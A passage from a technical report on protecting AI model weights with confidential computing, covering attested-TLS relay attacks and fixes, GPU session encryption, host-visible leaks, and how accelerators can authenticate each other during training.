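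Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, accepts the finding but disputes the conclusion that confidential computing is broken. He argues that the flaw is in one way of tying attestation to a connection, and that the hardware root of trust is unaffected. He is an executive at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software and has an interest in the answer. He seems to be right about the hardware, but a model owner's key can still go to the wrong machine even when the hardware works correctly.

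Sardar and colleagues go further and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. They note that its severity score is higher than those of several attacks on processors, but this is weak evidence because their list includes two such attacks that never received a score. The response of the companies involved is more persuasive. The Consortium's project closed its vulnerable code in July 2026, and a day later the draft standard was withdrawn by its authors. In September, Privasys, another supplier, moved two of its programs to a different design, while Sardar and colleagues still considered the designs from Edgeless Systems and Meta vulnerable.

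The analysis covers only connections between a client and a CVM in which the server alone proves its identity. The link between the CVM and the GPU uses another protocol, SPDM, so the results don't show whether that link has a similar weakness.

### Testing the remedies

The same numbers can show what different bindings achieve. The owner has received 16 from the attacker and shares the secret 2 with him.

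| What the report is tied to | Does the relay attack work? |
|---|---|
| The nonce alone | Yes |
| The CVM's signing key | Only if the attacker has a copy of the private key |
| The CVM's number for this connection, 17 | No, because the owner received 16 |
| A value derived from the finished connection's secret, 18 | No, because the owner's secret is 2 |

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes the third option in a system called TLSLatch. The CVM's report includes a hash of the number that the server sends for this connection, and the client calculates the same hash from the number it received. The attacker could pass on 17 instead of 16, but then could not calculate the shared secret without knowing 7. A stolen signing key does not help, because the attacker would need the secret number itself, which a server normally uses for only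 one connection. TLSLatch also has to make sure that the number came from a TLS connection inside the CVM, or an attacker could get it to attest to a number from outside. The application and its TLS library need no changes, which is attractive for companies with existing software.

Sardar and colleagues hold that a binding must include a secret that both ends share, but 17 is public. TLSLatch's method is not among the seven they tested, so it is unclear whether their objection defeats it.

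They prefer the fourth option. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) specifies a protocol that completes the TLS handshake before attestation begins. Both ends can then use an exporter, a function that derives a fresh value from the finished connection's secrets, and the CVM can include this value in its report. In a message to an internet standards mailing list, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, Sardar concludes that evidence without such a link to the connection remains vulnerable to relay attacks.

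Attesting after the handshake also lets the owner request a new report over the same connection whenever needed. This is useful because a report describes the accelerator's state at one moment, while a training run can last for weeks. A system that attests only during the handshake would have to reconnect for each new report.

In April 2026, Sardar's *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* listed no known attacks on this approach, which is weaker than a proof that none exist. The design also creates a new risk, because for a short time there is an encrypted connection to a machine that nobody has checked. If an application sends the decryption key during that time, the protection is lost. Paul Wouters raised this risk in SEAT, a working group of the internet standards body IETF, and said he had seen no formal analysis of how to stop an application from using the connection before attestation succeeds.

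Oina and Miladinovic report in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that version 0.9.0 of Cocos AI now requests the attestation report after the handshake and ties it to the server's public key and an exporter value that depends on the nonce. They call this level 2 binding and say it prevents the relay attack even if the private key leaks, but Sardar and colleagues consider level 2 insufficient. In August 2026 Cocos AI published two further advisories about its attestation, both with a severity score of 9.1.

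No finished standard settles whether attestation should start during or after the handshake. According to IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, the working group's list of documents, the group had adopted only a paper on goals and use cases by September 2026. Two competing protocols, one for attestation after the handshake and one that starts during it, were still individual proposals.

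Other researchers try to establish where the machine is or who runs it. *TEE Anchor* adds an organisation's endorsement to the attestation. An attacker is less likely to extract the private key if the machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation that keeps intruders away from its hardware. A connection diverted to the attacker's own server would fail the check. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) uses a machine's TPM to tie a CVM to that particular physical machine in a known data centre. It describes a possible implementation for Google Cloud and Intel processors.

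These proposals help a customer who trusts the cloud provider but fears outsiders. They help much less when the attacker is the provider, a threat that confidential accelerators are meant to withstand. *Proof of Cloud* does not trust the provider with the data, but it explicitly relies on the provider to issue honest certificates, so a provider could defeat it by falsely certifying a machine.

### Tying the GPU to the CVM

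When a CVM uses an accelerator, the model owner needs a secure connection to the CVM and also has to know that the GPU in the report is the one the CVM will use. The CPU and the GPU each sign their own report. Intel's combined attestation collects the two reports separately and returns the results in one token, but even if both results are valid, the token does not show that the devices are connected.

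At present, the owner relies on the CVM to establish which GPU it is connected to. The CVM's driver obtains the GPU's report through an encrypted session that ends at that GPU, so the owner can trust the connection if the CPU's report shows that the driver is genuine. If the CVM is malicious, or if an attacker has stolen a CPU's attestation key and forged its report, a genuine GPU report adds no protection, because the attacker can get one from any H100.

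In a conference talk in June 2026, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed "binding discrete components into trusted subsystems" among the difficulties they had met. They named relay and substitution as the attacks to prevent, and described the binding as an open problem that the industry must solve together. It becomes harder in a rack, where dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches must all prove that they belong to the same system.

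## The encrypted session between host and accelerator

A CVM and a GPU can exchange confidential data only if they share keys that the host does not know. On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the driver inside the CVM authenticates the GPU and agrees on a secret with it. The driver and the GPU then each hold one copy of every key that protects their traffic.

### The handshake

The two ends use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard by which devices authenticate, report measurements and agree on session keys. The driver starts the exchange, and the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU, answers. With the toy Diffie-Hellman numbers from the first section, a standard SPDM handshake runs as follows:

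1. The driver and the GPU agree on a version of the protocol and on the cryptographic methods they will use.
2. The driver fetches the GPU's certificate chain and checks it.
3. The driver picks the secret number 3 and sends the matching public number, 10, together with a random value.
4. The GPU picks 7 and replies with 17 and a random value of its own. It also signs a hash of the whole conversation so far.
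5. The driver checks the signature. Both sides calculate the shared secret, 14.
6. Each side sends an authentication tag that it could compute only with this secret.

If a hostile host replaces the GPU's 17 with its own number, 16, the driver's copy of the conversation contains 16, but the GPU signed one that contains 17, so the signature check fails and the driver stops. The signature also covers the first step, so the host can't secretly make the two sides use a weaker encryption method.

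The hypervisor might later try to take over by opening its own session. NVIDIA's operations guide for confidential GPUs explains that the GPU refuses a second session until a reset has erased its contents (NVIDIA, 2025). The hypervisor could therefore lock the customer out, but the customer's data would be gone from the GPU by the time the new session opened. The rule also inconveniences legitimate users, because unloading the driver destroys the keys and the GPU then needs a reset before anyone can use it again. NVIDIA tells customers to run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded between jobs.

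### 44 keys from one secret

The handshake produces a shared value called the master secret. On an H100, the driver and the GPU each derive the same 44 session keys from it, so no key crosses PCIe. In a toy version, suppose the master secret is 14 and the key for label *m* is the remainder when (14 + *m*)² is divided by 97. Label 1 then gives the key 31, and label 2 gives 62.

Gu and colleagues compiled the full list of keys by studying NVIDIA's open-source driver:

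| Part of the GPU | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Management commands and replies (2), small memory transfers (2), reports of two kinds of memory fault (2) |
| SEC2, the security processor | 6 | Data and commands from customers' programs (2) and from the drivers (2), commands to erase memory (2) |
| Eight copy engines, which move bulk data | 32 | Four keys per engine: one for each direction, separately for customers' programs and for the drivers |

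If both directions used the same key, the host could send the driver's own message back to it, and the tag would be valid. Using a separate key for each direction prevents this. Programs and drivers also have separate keys, so if a program leaks its keys, they can't be used to decrypt the drivers' traffic.

SEC2 can decrypt data and check signatures but cannot encrypt, so it has no keys for replies, and its signals to the driver are unprotected. Gu and colleagues could not find out why NVIDIA designed it this way.

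### From the CVM to the GPU and back

Suppose a program in the CVM copies a model's weights to the GPU. The software divides them into pieces and handles each piece in the same way:

1. The CVM encrypts the piece in its private memory with a copy engine's key and the current value of a counter, and adds an authentication tag.
2. It places the encrypted piece and the tag in the staging buffer, which the host can also read.
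3. The copy engine fetches them over PCIe.
4. It checks the tag with its own copies of the key and the counter. If the tag is correct, the engine decrypts the piece and writes it into the GPU's protected memory.
5. Both ends raise their counters by one.

Results return through the staging buffer in the opposite direction, under a different key.

If the host records piece 41 and delivers it again, the tag does not match because the copy engine's counter is already at 42. The host can't skip piece 41 either, because the copy engine would reject piece 42 while its counter is still at 41. Several streams of commands can share one copy engine and its keys, but each stream has its own pair of counters.

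A counter value must never repeat under the same key. With NVIDIA's encryption method, AES-GCM, two messages encrypted with the same key and the same value would reveal how their contents differ. The value is 96 bits long. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's software can replace a key automatically before its values run out.

Encrypting data on the CPU slows transfers. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured this on a server with eight B200s and Intel processors. Only about one CPU core at a time encrypts data for each GPU, which limits transfers to roughly 10 GB per second. Filling the 183 GB of usable memory on a B200 would take about 18 seconds at that speed. Adding threads did not help, and with 16 threads the transfer speed to the GPU fell to 5.4 GB per second.

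Confidential mode also slows commands. Submitting one small program to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 without it. In a test that imitated a language model with about 181 submissions per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long. When the software bundled these into a single submission, confidential mode lengthened the step by 4%. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, conclude that a well-configured system loses 1 to 3% of its throughput when running trained language models. Standard software without such adjustments can lose 30 to 40%.

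### The firewall around the GPU

Encrypting the traffic would achieve little if the host could read the decrypted weights in the GPU's memory. A host normally reaches a device through address windows on PCIe. On the H100, one window gives access to the control registers and another to the memory. In confidential mode, the GPU hides most of the registers and stops the host from using the second window to reach the protected region, which takes up most of the memory.

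The GPU also restricts its own components. Once the circuits that run customers' programs have used the protected region, they can't access memory outside it, so a faulty program can't write weights directly where the host could read them. Copy engines can move data out of the region, but they encrypt it on the way.

Gu and colleagues scanned the registers and found that 7.94% of positions returned non-zero values without confidential mode, compared with 0.02% with it. Nearly all the other positions read as zero, so an attacker cannot tell a hidden register from an unused address.

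The researchers know what at least one of the values that the host can still read is for. It is a pointer that advances whenever the GPU reports a memory fault. The scan only read the registers, so it does not show which ones a hostile host could write to.

### What the host can still observe

Gu and colleagues also examined six data paths between a CVM and a single H100. To study the management commands, they looked at the shared memory from the hypervisor's side, as an attacker would.

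| Path | What NVIDIA protects | What remains exposed | Effect that the researchers infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management commands to the GSP | Contents of commands and replies | Queue positions, sequence numbers, number of parts in a message | The host can follow activity and sometimes guess the type of command. It might reorder, repeat or drop commands. |
| Small memory transfers through the GSP | The data | Duration | The host might distinguish large transfers from small ones. |
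| Memory fault reports | The reports | The pointer mentioned above | The host can tell that a fault has occurred. The risk is low because faults are rare. |
| Unified virtual memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU automatically | The data and most commands | The queue that SEC2 uses to set up this path | The host might point SEC2 to other commands, but SEC2 should reject any without a valid signature. |
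| Erasing memory | Commands are signed | The commands' contents and the signals that report completion | The host can observe when the GPU erases memory, and might falsify the signals. |
| Programs and data sent through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform | Unknown | Unknown | The software is closed-source. |

The management commands are the most worrying of the paths the researchers could inspect, because weaknesses there could compromise both secrecy and correct execution. The researchers decoded 1,588 types of command and found that the contents were encrypted but the surrounding information was not. They infer from this layout which manipulations are possible, but do not report carrying any out.

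The small-transfer measurements covered 4,394 operations during the life of one CVM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. An attacker could use this timing difference to learn something about the GPU's activity, but not the contents of its memory.

These leaks would not give a thief the weights. They matter more to a customer who wants to hide what kind of work the GPU is doing or needs to be sure that it carries out every command exactly once.

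The study's largest gap is the CUDA path, since it carries the weights, the training data and the customer's programs. Gu and colleagues intercepted calls to an encryption library and saw CUDA use the expected session keys, but they had to infer the rest. Asad and Grunseid moved 8.25 GiB from a Blackwell GPU to a CVM and counted 17,505 calls to the decryption function, which together processed 8.44 GiB. This suggests that the software encrypted all of the bulk data, at least in that direction.

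Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA. They recommend encrypting the queue information as well, and making operations take the same time regardless of size. Earlier NVIDIA drivers signed the commands for erasing memory with a key that also had other uses, but newer drivers have two keys just for these commands. One is an encryption key that the driver does not yet use, so NVIDIA may intend to encrypt the commands later.

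### Direct access to the CVM's memory

Many of these leaks arise because the CVM and the GPU must communicate through memory that the host can read. NVIDIA also had to adapt older software one path at a time, which makes it easy to overlook something. A newer approach lets the GPU access the CVM's private memory directly.

The encrypted session between host and accelerator combines two standards. PCIe IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts and authenticates traffic on the PCIe link, using hardware at both ends. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) defines how a confidential virtual machine (CVM) admits a device to its trusted area. Intel implements this combination as TDX Connect, and AMD implements it as SEV-TIO.

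Each end has a security manager. On the CPU side, AMD uses firmware on a separate processor, and Intel uses software that runs in a protected mode of the CPU. A CVM admits a GPU in four steps:

1. The two security managers authenticate the GPU with SPDM and install the keys for the PCIe link. The host's operating system passes the messages along but never learns the keys.
2. The host assigns the GPU to the CVM, and the GPU locks its configuration.
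3. The CVM obtains the GPU's certificates, its measurements and a report on its configuration, and decides whether to trust it.
4. If the CVM accepts the GPU, the security managers move it into a "run" state, in which it may read and write private memory. The CPU continues to block devices that the CVM has not accepted.

If the host changes a locked setting afterwards, the GPU leaves the run state and loses its access.

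The CPU no longer has to encrypt each piece in software or copy it to a staging buffer, so transfers should be faster. The driver could also keep its command queues in private memory, where the host can't read them. But the CVM has to trust the GPU more. A GPU running malicious firmware can read only what the CVM sends it through a staging buffer, whereas with direct access it might read or alter other data in the CVM, including keys unrelated to the GPU.

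### When direct access will be available

Direct access needs support from the CPU, the GPU, their firmware and the operating system. Any PCIe switch between the two chips must also let the encrypted traffic through. Nertney and Mandakolathur described direct access in August 2025 as a future option for Blackwell GPUs with compatible CPUs. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid's B200s still used staging buffers, even with recent versions of Linux and NVIDIA's driver.

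Linux gained its first support for encrypted PCIe links in version 6.19, released in February 2026. Williams writes in *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'* that three vendors had working code but that this version included only AMD's. That code sets up the encrypted link but does not yet give a device access to private memory.

Later that month, Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, proposed the next part for AMD processors, in which a CVM locks and accepts a device. He describes two further phases, one for access to private memory and one for checking the device's certificates and measurements. Until the last phase is complete, Linux can encrypt the link but does not give the CVM everything it needs to assess the device.

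Intel's code is at an earlier stage. Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, proposed support for encrypted links in March and hoped to get it into Linux 7.1, a schedule he called "quite aggressive". A reviewer was still discussing that version in July. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported that Intel planned to add TDX Connect but had not said when it would be available. Customers who rented a confidential GPU in late 2026 were therefore still likely to get one that used staging buffers.

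### Why a break-in to the CVM defeats the GPU's protection

The GPU's protection depends on the CPU's TEE because the CVM holds the master secret and all 44 session keys, and it holds the unencrypted weights before sending them to the GPU. An attacker inside the CVM can therefore steal the weights without breaking any encryption. The simplest method is to copy them from the CVM's memory. If they are already on the GPU, the attacker can use the session keys to make a copy engine send them back.

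The GPU cannot detect that these commands are malicious, because they come from the machine that opened the session and carry correct tags and counters. The firewall doesn't help either, because it blocks the host and not the CVM.

If a flaw in the CPU's TEE lets the hypervisor read the CVM's memory, an attacker who controls the hypervisor can take the same keys and weights without running a program in the CVM.

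Even after such an attack, the GPU's device identity key and attestation key remain inside the chip, so the attacker cannot use them to sign false reports elsewhere. The session keys also become useless after the next reset, but neither protection helps the owner of weights that the attacker has already copied.

Direct access would increase the dependence on the CPU, because the CPU's security manager would control the keys for the PCIe link and identify the device at the other end to the CVM. An attacker who took control of the security manager could pass off a fake GPU as genuine.

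A single CVM can control up to eight GPUs, and its driver has a separate session with each, so one break-in exposes all of them. The SL5 standard's ban on host-mediated trust is meant to avoid this kind of dependence. To comply, accelerators would have to check each other's certificates themselves and agree on keys that no CPU ever holds.

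## How accelerators can authenticate each other

Accelerators in a training job exchange weights and gradients at every step, and the host's software or network often carries the messages. Two accelerators, A and B, therefore need a session key that the host cannot learn or influence. Such a key prevents a hostile host from reading or changing their traffic, though the host can still delay or block it.

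The handshake between a driver and a GPU is not enough for two accelerators to authenticate each other, because only the GPU proves its identity. The GPU can accept an anonymous driver because a reset has just erased its memory, so there is nothing on it to steal. An accelerator in the middle of a job already holds weights, so it and its partner must each check the other's identity before sending anything.

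### A handshake between two accelerators

The handshake below is an illustration made of standard parts, not any manufacturer's protocol, although SPDM's mutual authentication option works similarly. Each accelerator starts with a copy of the manufacturer's root certificate and a list of approved firmware hashes. They use the public numbers 23 and 5 again for the Diffie-Hellman exchange.

1. A picks the secret number 3 and the nonce 61. It sends B the nonce, its public number, 10, and its certificate chain.
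2. B picks the secret number 7 and the nonce 28. It replies with the nonce, its public number, 17, its certificate chain and its measurements. It also signs a hash of both messages with its attestation key.
3. A follows B's certificates to the root, checks the signature and looks for the measurements in its list. If anything is wrong, it stops.
4. A sends its own measurements and signs a hash of the whole conversation so far.
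5. B makes the same checks on A.
6. Both calculate the shared secret, 14, and derive session keys from it. Each then sends the other a tag that it could compute only with these keys.

The session keys depend on both the secret and the conversation. In a toy version, suppose the secret is 14, the hash of the conversation is 40, and the key for label *m* is the remainder when (14 + 40 + *m*)² is divided by 97. Label 1 gives the key for messages from A to B, which is 18, and label 2 gives the key for messages from B to A, which is 32. If the host had changed a message so that B's copy of the conversation had the hash 52, B's key for label 1 would be 27, and the tags would not match.

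Each signature must cover both certificate chains. Otherwise, a host with access to another genuine accelerator, C, could replace A's certificates and signature with C's. The host would still not know the key, but B would attribute A's messages to C. The handshake above prevents this because B would sign a conversation containing C's certificates, and A would reject the signature because its own copy of the conversation contains A's certificates.

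### What a hostile host can try

A program that imitates B has no certified key, so it cannot sign A's nonce. If the host lets the real B answer but replaces the 17, B's signature no longer matches, just as it would in the handshake between a driver and a GPU. A reply that the host recorded yesterday fails too, because its signature covers yesterday's nonce, 61, and A's nonce today is 85.

If B runs old firmware with a known flaw, its measurements are not on A's list, and the host cannot change them without invalidating the signature. The host could wait until the handshake is over, then reset B and load the old firmware. This fails if a reset also erases B's session keys, because A and B then need a new handshake. Firmware updates without a restart are harder to guard against. B would have to discard its session keys before such an update, or A would have to request new measurements at intervals.

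Both accelerators also need to know whether the manufacturer has revoked a certificate. An accelerator that gets the time from the host cannot tell whether a revocation response has expired, so it should include a nonce when it requests one. Alternatively, the job's owner could check all the certificates before the job starts.

No handshake can stop the host from dropping messages. If the host does this during the handshake, the accelerators cannot agree on a key, and they should send nothing rather than fall back on an unencrypted connection. They also should not silently continue without the missing accelerator, because that would let the host influence the model without breaking any encryption. For example, if seven accelerators compute a gradient of +0.5 for a weight and the eighth computes −0.7, the average is 0.35, but it becomes 0.5 if the host cuts off the eighth.

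### Why a genuine accelerator may not belong to the job

The handshake does not keep out a genuine accelerator that an attacker has bought or rented. If the host connects A to such an accelerator, C, all the checks succeed and A sends C the weights.

What the attacker gains depends on who controls C. A GPU carries out the commands of the CVM that opened its session, so if that CVM is the attacker's, its driver can make C send the CVM everything that arrives from A. C's certificates and firmware measurements don't show who controls C, because they don't cover the CVM. An accelerator with a fixed program, such as Graphcore's IPU, is safer in this respect because A can compare the hash of C's program with that of an approved program that never outputs the weights.

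To keep out accelerators that don't belong, the job's owner can sign a manifest, a file that specifies who may take part and under what conditions. A manifest for a job with eight GPUs might contain these entries:

| Entry | Example | Attack it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Job and run number | Job 17, run 4 | Reusing the manifest of an earlier run |
| Members | Hashes of eight device identity keys | Adding a genuine accelerator that the attacker owns |
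| Firmware | Hashes of approved versions | Adding a member with a known flaw |
| Controlling software | Hash of the CVM's software | Making a member obey an attacker's CVM |
| Program | Hash of the training program | Running a program that leaks the weights |

A and B would each add a hash of their manifest to the handshake, check that the two hashes match, and look up each other's identity key in the list. They would also need evidence of the CVM behind each GPU, which only a CPU's attestation report can provide.

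The host could give the accelerators a manifest that it wrote and signed itself. To guard against this, each accelerator can include the hash of its manifest in its attestation report, and the owner can release the decryption keys only to accelerators that report the right hash. If they do this, the accelerators do not need to recognise the owner's signature. The host could still use a false manifest to assemble a group of accelerators that trust each other, but the group would never receive the weights.

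Instead of a complete list of members, the owner can give each accelerator a membership credential, a short certificate stating, for example, that C may join job 17 until Friday. This is convenient if the owner does not know all the members at the start. However, if the owner wants to remove an accelerator, the others will accept its credential until it expires, unless they also receive a list of withdrawn credentials.

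Private AI Compute is Google's cloud service for processing requests from users' phones on CPUs and TPUs. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) quotes Google as saying that each workload "cryptographically validates the workload credentials of the other". A workload is a program running on one of the service's computers, so these credentials belong to software rather than to individual chips.

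Petrie and Aarne propose a related check for flexHEG. The secure processor next to each accelerator would encrypt outgoing data so that only accelerators it selects could read it. Under an agreement that limits the size of training clusters, this could keep extra accelerators out.

Cloud customers may not know in advance which chips they will get, so their manifest can specify a model of accelerator, its firmware and its program instead of individual chips. This works as long as nobody has extracted the keys from any chip of that model, because an attacker with the keys from just one could pose as a member of any job that accepts the model.

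Whoever signs manifests can admit any device. The SL5 standard's rule that two people must approve sensitive operations could also apply to signing manifests. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing the rule by splitting secrets between people, so that neither could sign alone.

### Four ways to introduce accelerators to each other

Accelerators can get their keys in four main ways. All of them rely on the manufacturer, which certifies the chips, but they differ in who else the owner of the weights must trust.

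| Who introduces A and B | How they get a key | Whom the owner must also trust | If that party is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A CVM | The CVM creates a key and sends it to both | The CPU's TEE and the CVM's software | The attacker can read and change all traffic between A and B |
| Nobody | They attest to each other and agree on a key | Whoever signs the manifest | The attacker can admit new members |
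| A fabric controller, which manages the links and switches | It sends them a key, or confirms their identities so that they can agree on one | The controller's hardware, firmware and administrators | The attacker can admit new members, and can read the traffic if the controller created the key |
| Outside data owners | Each owner checks the accelerators and releases keys to them | The owner's own verifier | The attacker gets that owner's data |

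Having a CVM distribute the keys is the simplest choice for GPUs in one server. The CVM already has an encrypted session with each GPU, so it can create a key for A and B and send it to both. The GPUs don't have to read certificates or check signatures. But because the CVM then has every key, this is a form of host-mediated trust, which the SL5 standard forbids.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), which reports the same H100 research by Gu and colleagues, describes how two GPUs could use such keys to exchange data. GPU A would encrypt the data and write it to a staging buffer in the small part of a GPU's memory outside the protected region. GPU B would then copy the data from the buffer and decrypt it into its own protected region. Each pair of GPUs would need its own key, but the researchers don't specify who would create it.

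NVIDIA has patented a similar idea. *Implementing trusted executing environments across multiple processor devices* (Rogers, Overby and colleagues, 2025, US patent 12,219,057) describes a TEE that includes several accelerators. Each GPU can run in a secure mode with a protected memory region, and a cryptographic key protects data moving between the accelerators. The abstract is consistent with either a key from a CVM or one that the GPUs agree on themselves. NVIDIA applied for the patent in September 2021 and received it in February 2025. The patent does not show that NVIDIA has built the invention. According to NVIDIA's release notes, Hopper GPUs that share a CVM still exchange data unencrypted over NVLink.

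The SL5 standard requires direct attestation, but the accelerator's firmware must then read certificates, compare measurements and check the manifest. Each addition to the firmware can introduce bugs. Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, as evidence that an accelerator can work without a trusted CPU. In Ascend-CC, the accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware attests to the sequence of tasks it carries out.

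A Baidu patent application shows how a design can avoid giving the host any keys and still depend on it. Liu and Cheng (2021), in *Method for Key Sharing Between Accelerators in Virtual Channel with Switch*, have the host send each accelerator a list of partners. The accelerators then create a different session key for each pair:

1. A and B send each other two public keys, a permanent root key and a second key derived from it. Each uses its private root key to show that both are its own.
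2. A picks a nonce and encrypts it with B's derived public key.
3. B picks a second nonce and sends both nonces back, encrypted with A's derived public key.
4. Each calculates the session key from the two nonces.

Neither the host nor the switch between the accelerators has this key. However, A can confirm B's root key by checking with the host or by comparing it with an earlier copy. If the accelerators have never connected before, a malicious host could confirm a root key of its own, run separate handshakes with A and B, and read everything they send each other. It could also add an attacker's accelerator to the list. Liu and Cheng protect the host with secure boot and, optionally, a CPU TEE, so their design assumes the host can be trusted to some extent.

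The handshake has a second weakness. B's reply contains both nonces, so anyone who records it and later obtains A's derived private key can calculate the session key and decrypt the recorded traffic. If the two sides use Diffie-Hellman and erase their secret numbers after the handshake, a private key stolen later can't be used to decrypt recorded traffic.

Google's Private AI Compute is a deployed distributed system in which, according to Google, trusted nodes attest to each other and encrypt their connections. The TPU nodes run only attested workloads, on a hardened platform that Google says is comparable to a typical TEE. The security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed the encrypted channels and the TPU platform, but not the AMD technology that protects the CPU nodes. The service shows that mutual attestation is practical between programs on different computers. SL5 also requires each accelerator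 to authenticate the others itself.

A fabric controller suits large groups because it can check each accelerator once, instead of leaving every pair to check each other. If the controller creates the keys, an attacker who takes it over can read everything the accelerators send each other. It is safer for the controller to only sign membership credentials and for the accelerators to then agree on keys themselves. The attacker can then add accelerators to the group but can't read what the existing members send each other.

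An outside data owner can also help accelerators authenticate each other. If the owner verifies the attestations of eight accelerators and sends each of them the same secret, the accelerators can use it to recognise each other. The owner does not have to trust anyone else's verdict on the accelerators, but has to be reachable whenever a job starts.

### ITX: training without a trusted CPU

ITX uses the last of these approaches to let several parties train a model together, although none of them trusts the cloud company or the other parties. Suppose a developer has a model and two hospitals have patient data. Vaswani and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

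1. When the developer compiles the model, the compiler also produces a job manifest with a hash of the program for each IPU and a schedule of which encryption keys the chip needs at which point.
2. Each party encrypts its own contribution, creates a fresh public number for key agreement and signs it. All of this goes to the cloud server.
3. The CCU, ITX's root of trust, locks the host out and erases the IPU's memory. It then checks the parties' signatures and creates a fresh public number of its own.
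4. The CCU signs an attestation report. Besides the chip's configuration and the hash of the manifest, the report contains the CCU's public number, the fingerprint of every party's certificate, and a list of who supplies which data and who will receive the finished model.
5. Each party checks the report. A hospital can see here whether an unexpected party has joined or whether somebody else is due to get the model.
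6. A party that agrees calculates a secret shared with the CCU and uses it to send the CCU the keys to its data. The party can then go offline.
7. The CCU loads the keys into the IPU's encryption circuits and starts the job.

The host carries all the messages and controls when the job starts, but it never has a key. If it requests the wrong key at any point in the schedule, decryption fails and the job ends.

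Each party also sends the CCU a secret nonce. The CCU combines the nonces to derive one key for checkpoints and another for the finished model. In a toy version with three nonces, 20, 31 and 8, the CCU adds a label to their sum, squares the result and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. Label 1 gives the checkpoint key, 11, and label 2 gives the model key, 35. As long as one honest party picks a new nonce, both keys are new. The CCU needs the old nonces to resume from a checkpoint, so either hospital can prevent it from resuming by withholding its nonce.

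Vaswani and colleagues tested ITX on a development board by training three image-recognition models of different sizes on 50,000 small pictures. The models were equally accurate with and without protection.

| Model | Pictures per second without ITX | With ITX | Additional time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 27,430 | 17,342 | 58% |
| ResNet-56 | 8,846 | 7,734 | 14% |
| ResNet-110 | 2,939 | 2,849 | 3% |

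The paper's headline figure of less than 5% overhead therefore applies only to the largest model, which took 1,123 seconds to train with ITX and 1,089 without it, a difference of 34 seconds. The speeds in the table imply that the smallest model also took about 34 seconds longer, but it trained in only about a minute without ITX. Nearly all of the extra time went into starting and ending the protected job, and only 4% into encryption during training. For a model that trains for days, the overhead should be negligible, at least on a single chip.

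All the tests used one IPU, because the prototype's software could not protect a job on two. The links between IPUs are unencrypted, so the 3% does not cover protecting traffic between accelerators, which is often the largest part of the traffic in a training cluster. Vaswani and colleagues propose adding encryption circuits to the links between IPUs in a later chip. IPUs on different boards would also need a way to authenticate each other, such as the handshake above.

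The chip is supposed to hash the decrypted program and compare the result with the manifest, but the prototype does not do this. This matters when the parties distrust each other, because a dishonest developer working with the host could show the hospitals one program and load another that leaks their data. Resuming from a checkpoint was also designed but not implemented.

### One key per pair or one for the group

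If every accelerator may exchange data with every other, *n* accelerators form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Eight accelerators form 28 pairs, and the 72 GPUs in one of NVIDIA's racks form 2,556. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) assumes pairwise keys, with different keys for the connection between two GPUs and the connection between a GPU and the CPU. It also assumes that only the chip packages are trusted.

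With one key for each direction, a GPU in the rack stores 142 keys for its 71 partners in less than 5 kilobytes. The handshakes take more work than storing the keys, because each GPU must take part in 71 of them and check 71 certificate chains, but they are needed only when the job starts or the membership changes.

Many jobs don't need to connect every pair of accelerators. In the ring method from the first section, each accelerator sends gradients only to the next one, so eight accelerators need eight connections and 72 need 72. In an example from Liu and Cheng, three accelerators are each divided into four virtual ones, and each virtual accelerator works with one partner on each of the other two chips. This requires 12 keys, compared with 66 for all pairs.

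The alternative is a group key that all members share:

| | One key per pair | One group key |
|---|---|---|
| Keys for 8 accelerators | 28 | 1 |
| Keys for 72 accelerators | 2,556 | 1 |
| Sending the same data to 71 others | Encrypt it 71 times | Encrypt it once |
| Connections that one compromised member exposes, of 28 | 7 | 28 |
| The same for 72 accelerators, of 2,556 | 71 | 2,556 |
| Removing a member | The others delete the keys they shared with it | All the others need a new key |

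The table counts one key per pair, not one for each direction. The entry for the group key applies to an attacker who can also tap the other connections. That attacker could also decrypt earlier recordings, back to the last key change.

A group key also makes it impossible to tell from a tag which member sent a message. If C is compromised, it can send B a false gradient with A's name on it, and the tag will be correct because all three have the same key. With pairwise keys, C can send false gradients only in its own name.

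Counters are another problem because their values must not repeat under one key, and 72 GPUs with independent counters would all start with the same value. Each sender therefore needs its own range, for example by putting its GPU number in the first 7 of the value's 96 bits. ITX similarly includes the IPU and core numbers in the value when several parts of a chip read data under one key.

Accelerators could also derive a separate key for each pair from one group secret. This solves the counter problem and needs fewer handshakes. However, an attacker who breaks into one accelerator can calculate the keys of all the other pairs, because every member knows the group secret.

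The protection pairwise keys give depends on how the job divides the model. If each accelerator holds a complete copy of the weights, an attacker who compromises one accelerator gets all the weights, whichever keys the group uses. If eight accelerators each hold an eighth of the model and exchange only activations, pairwise keys limit the attacker to one eighth of the weights and the activations that pass through the compromised chip. With a group key, the attacker could also read the activations on every other link and replace them without detection.

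## Protected links inside a server and a rack

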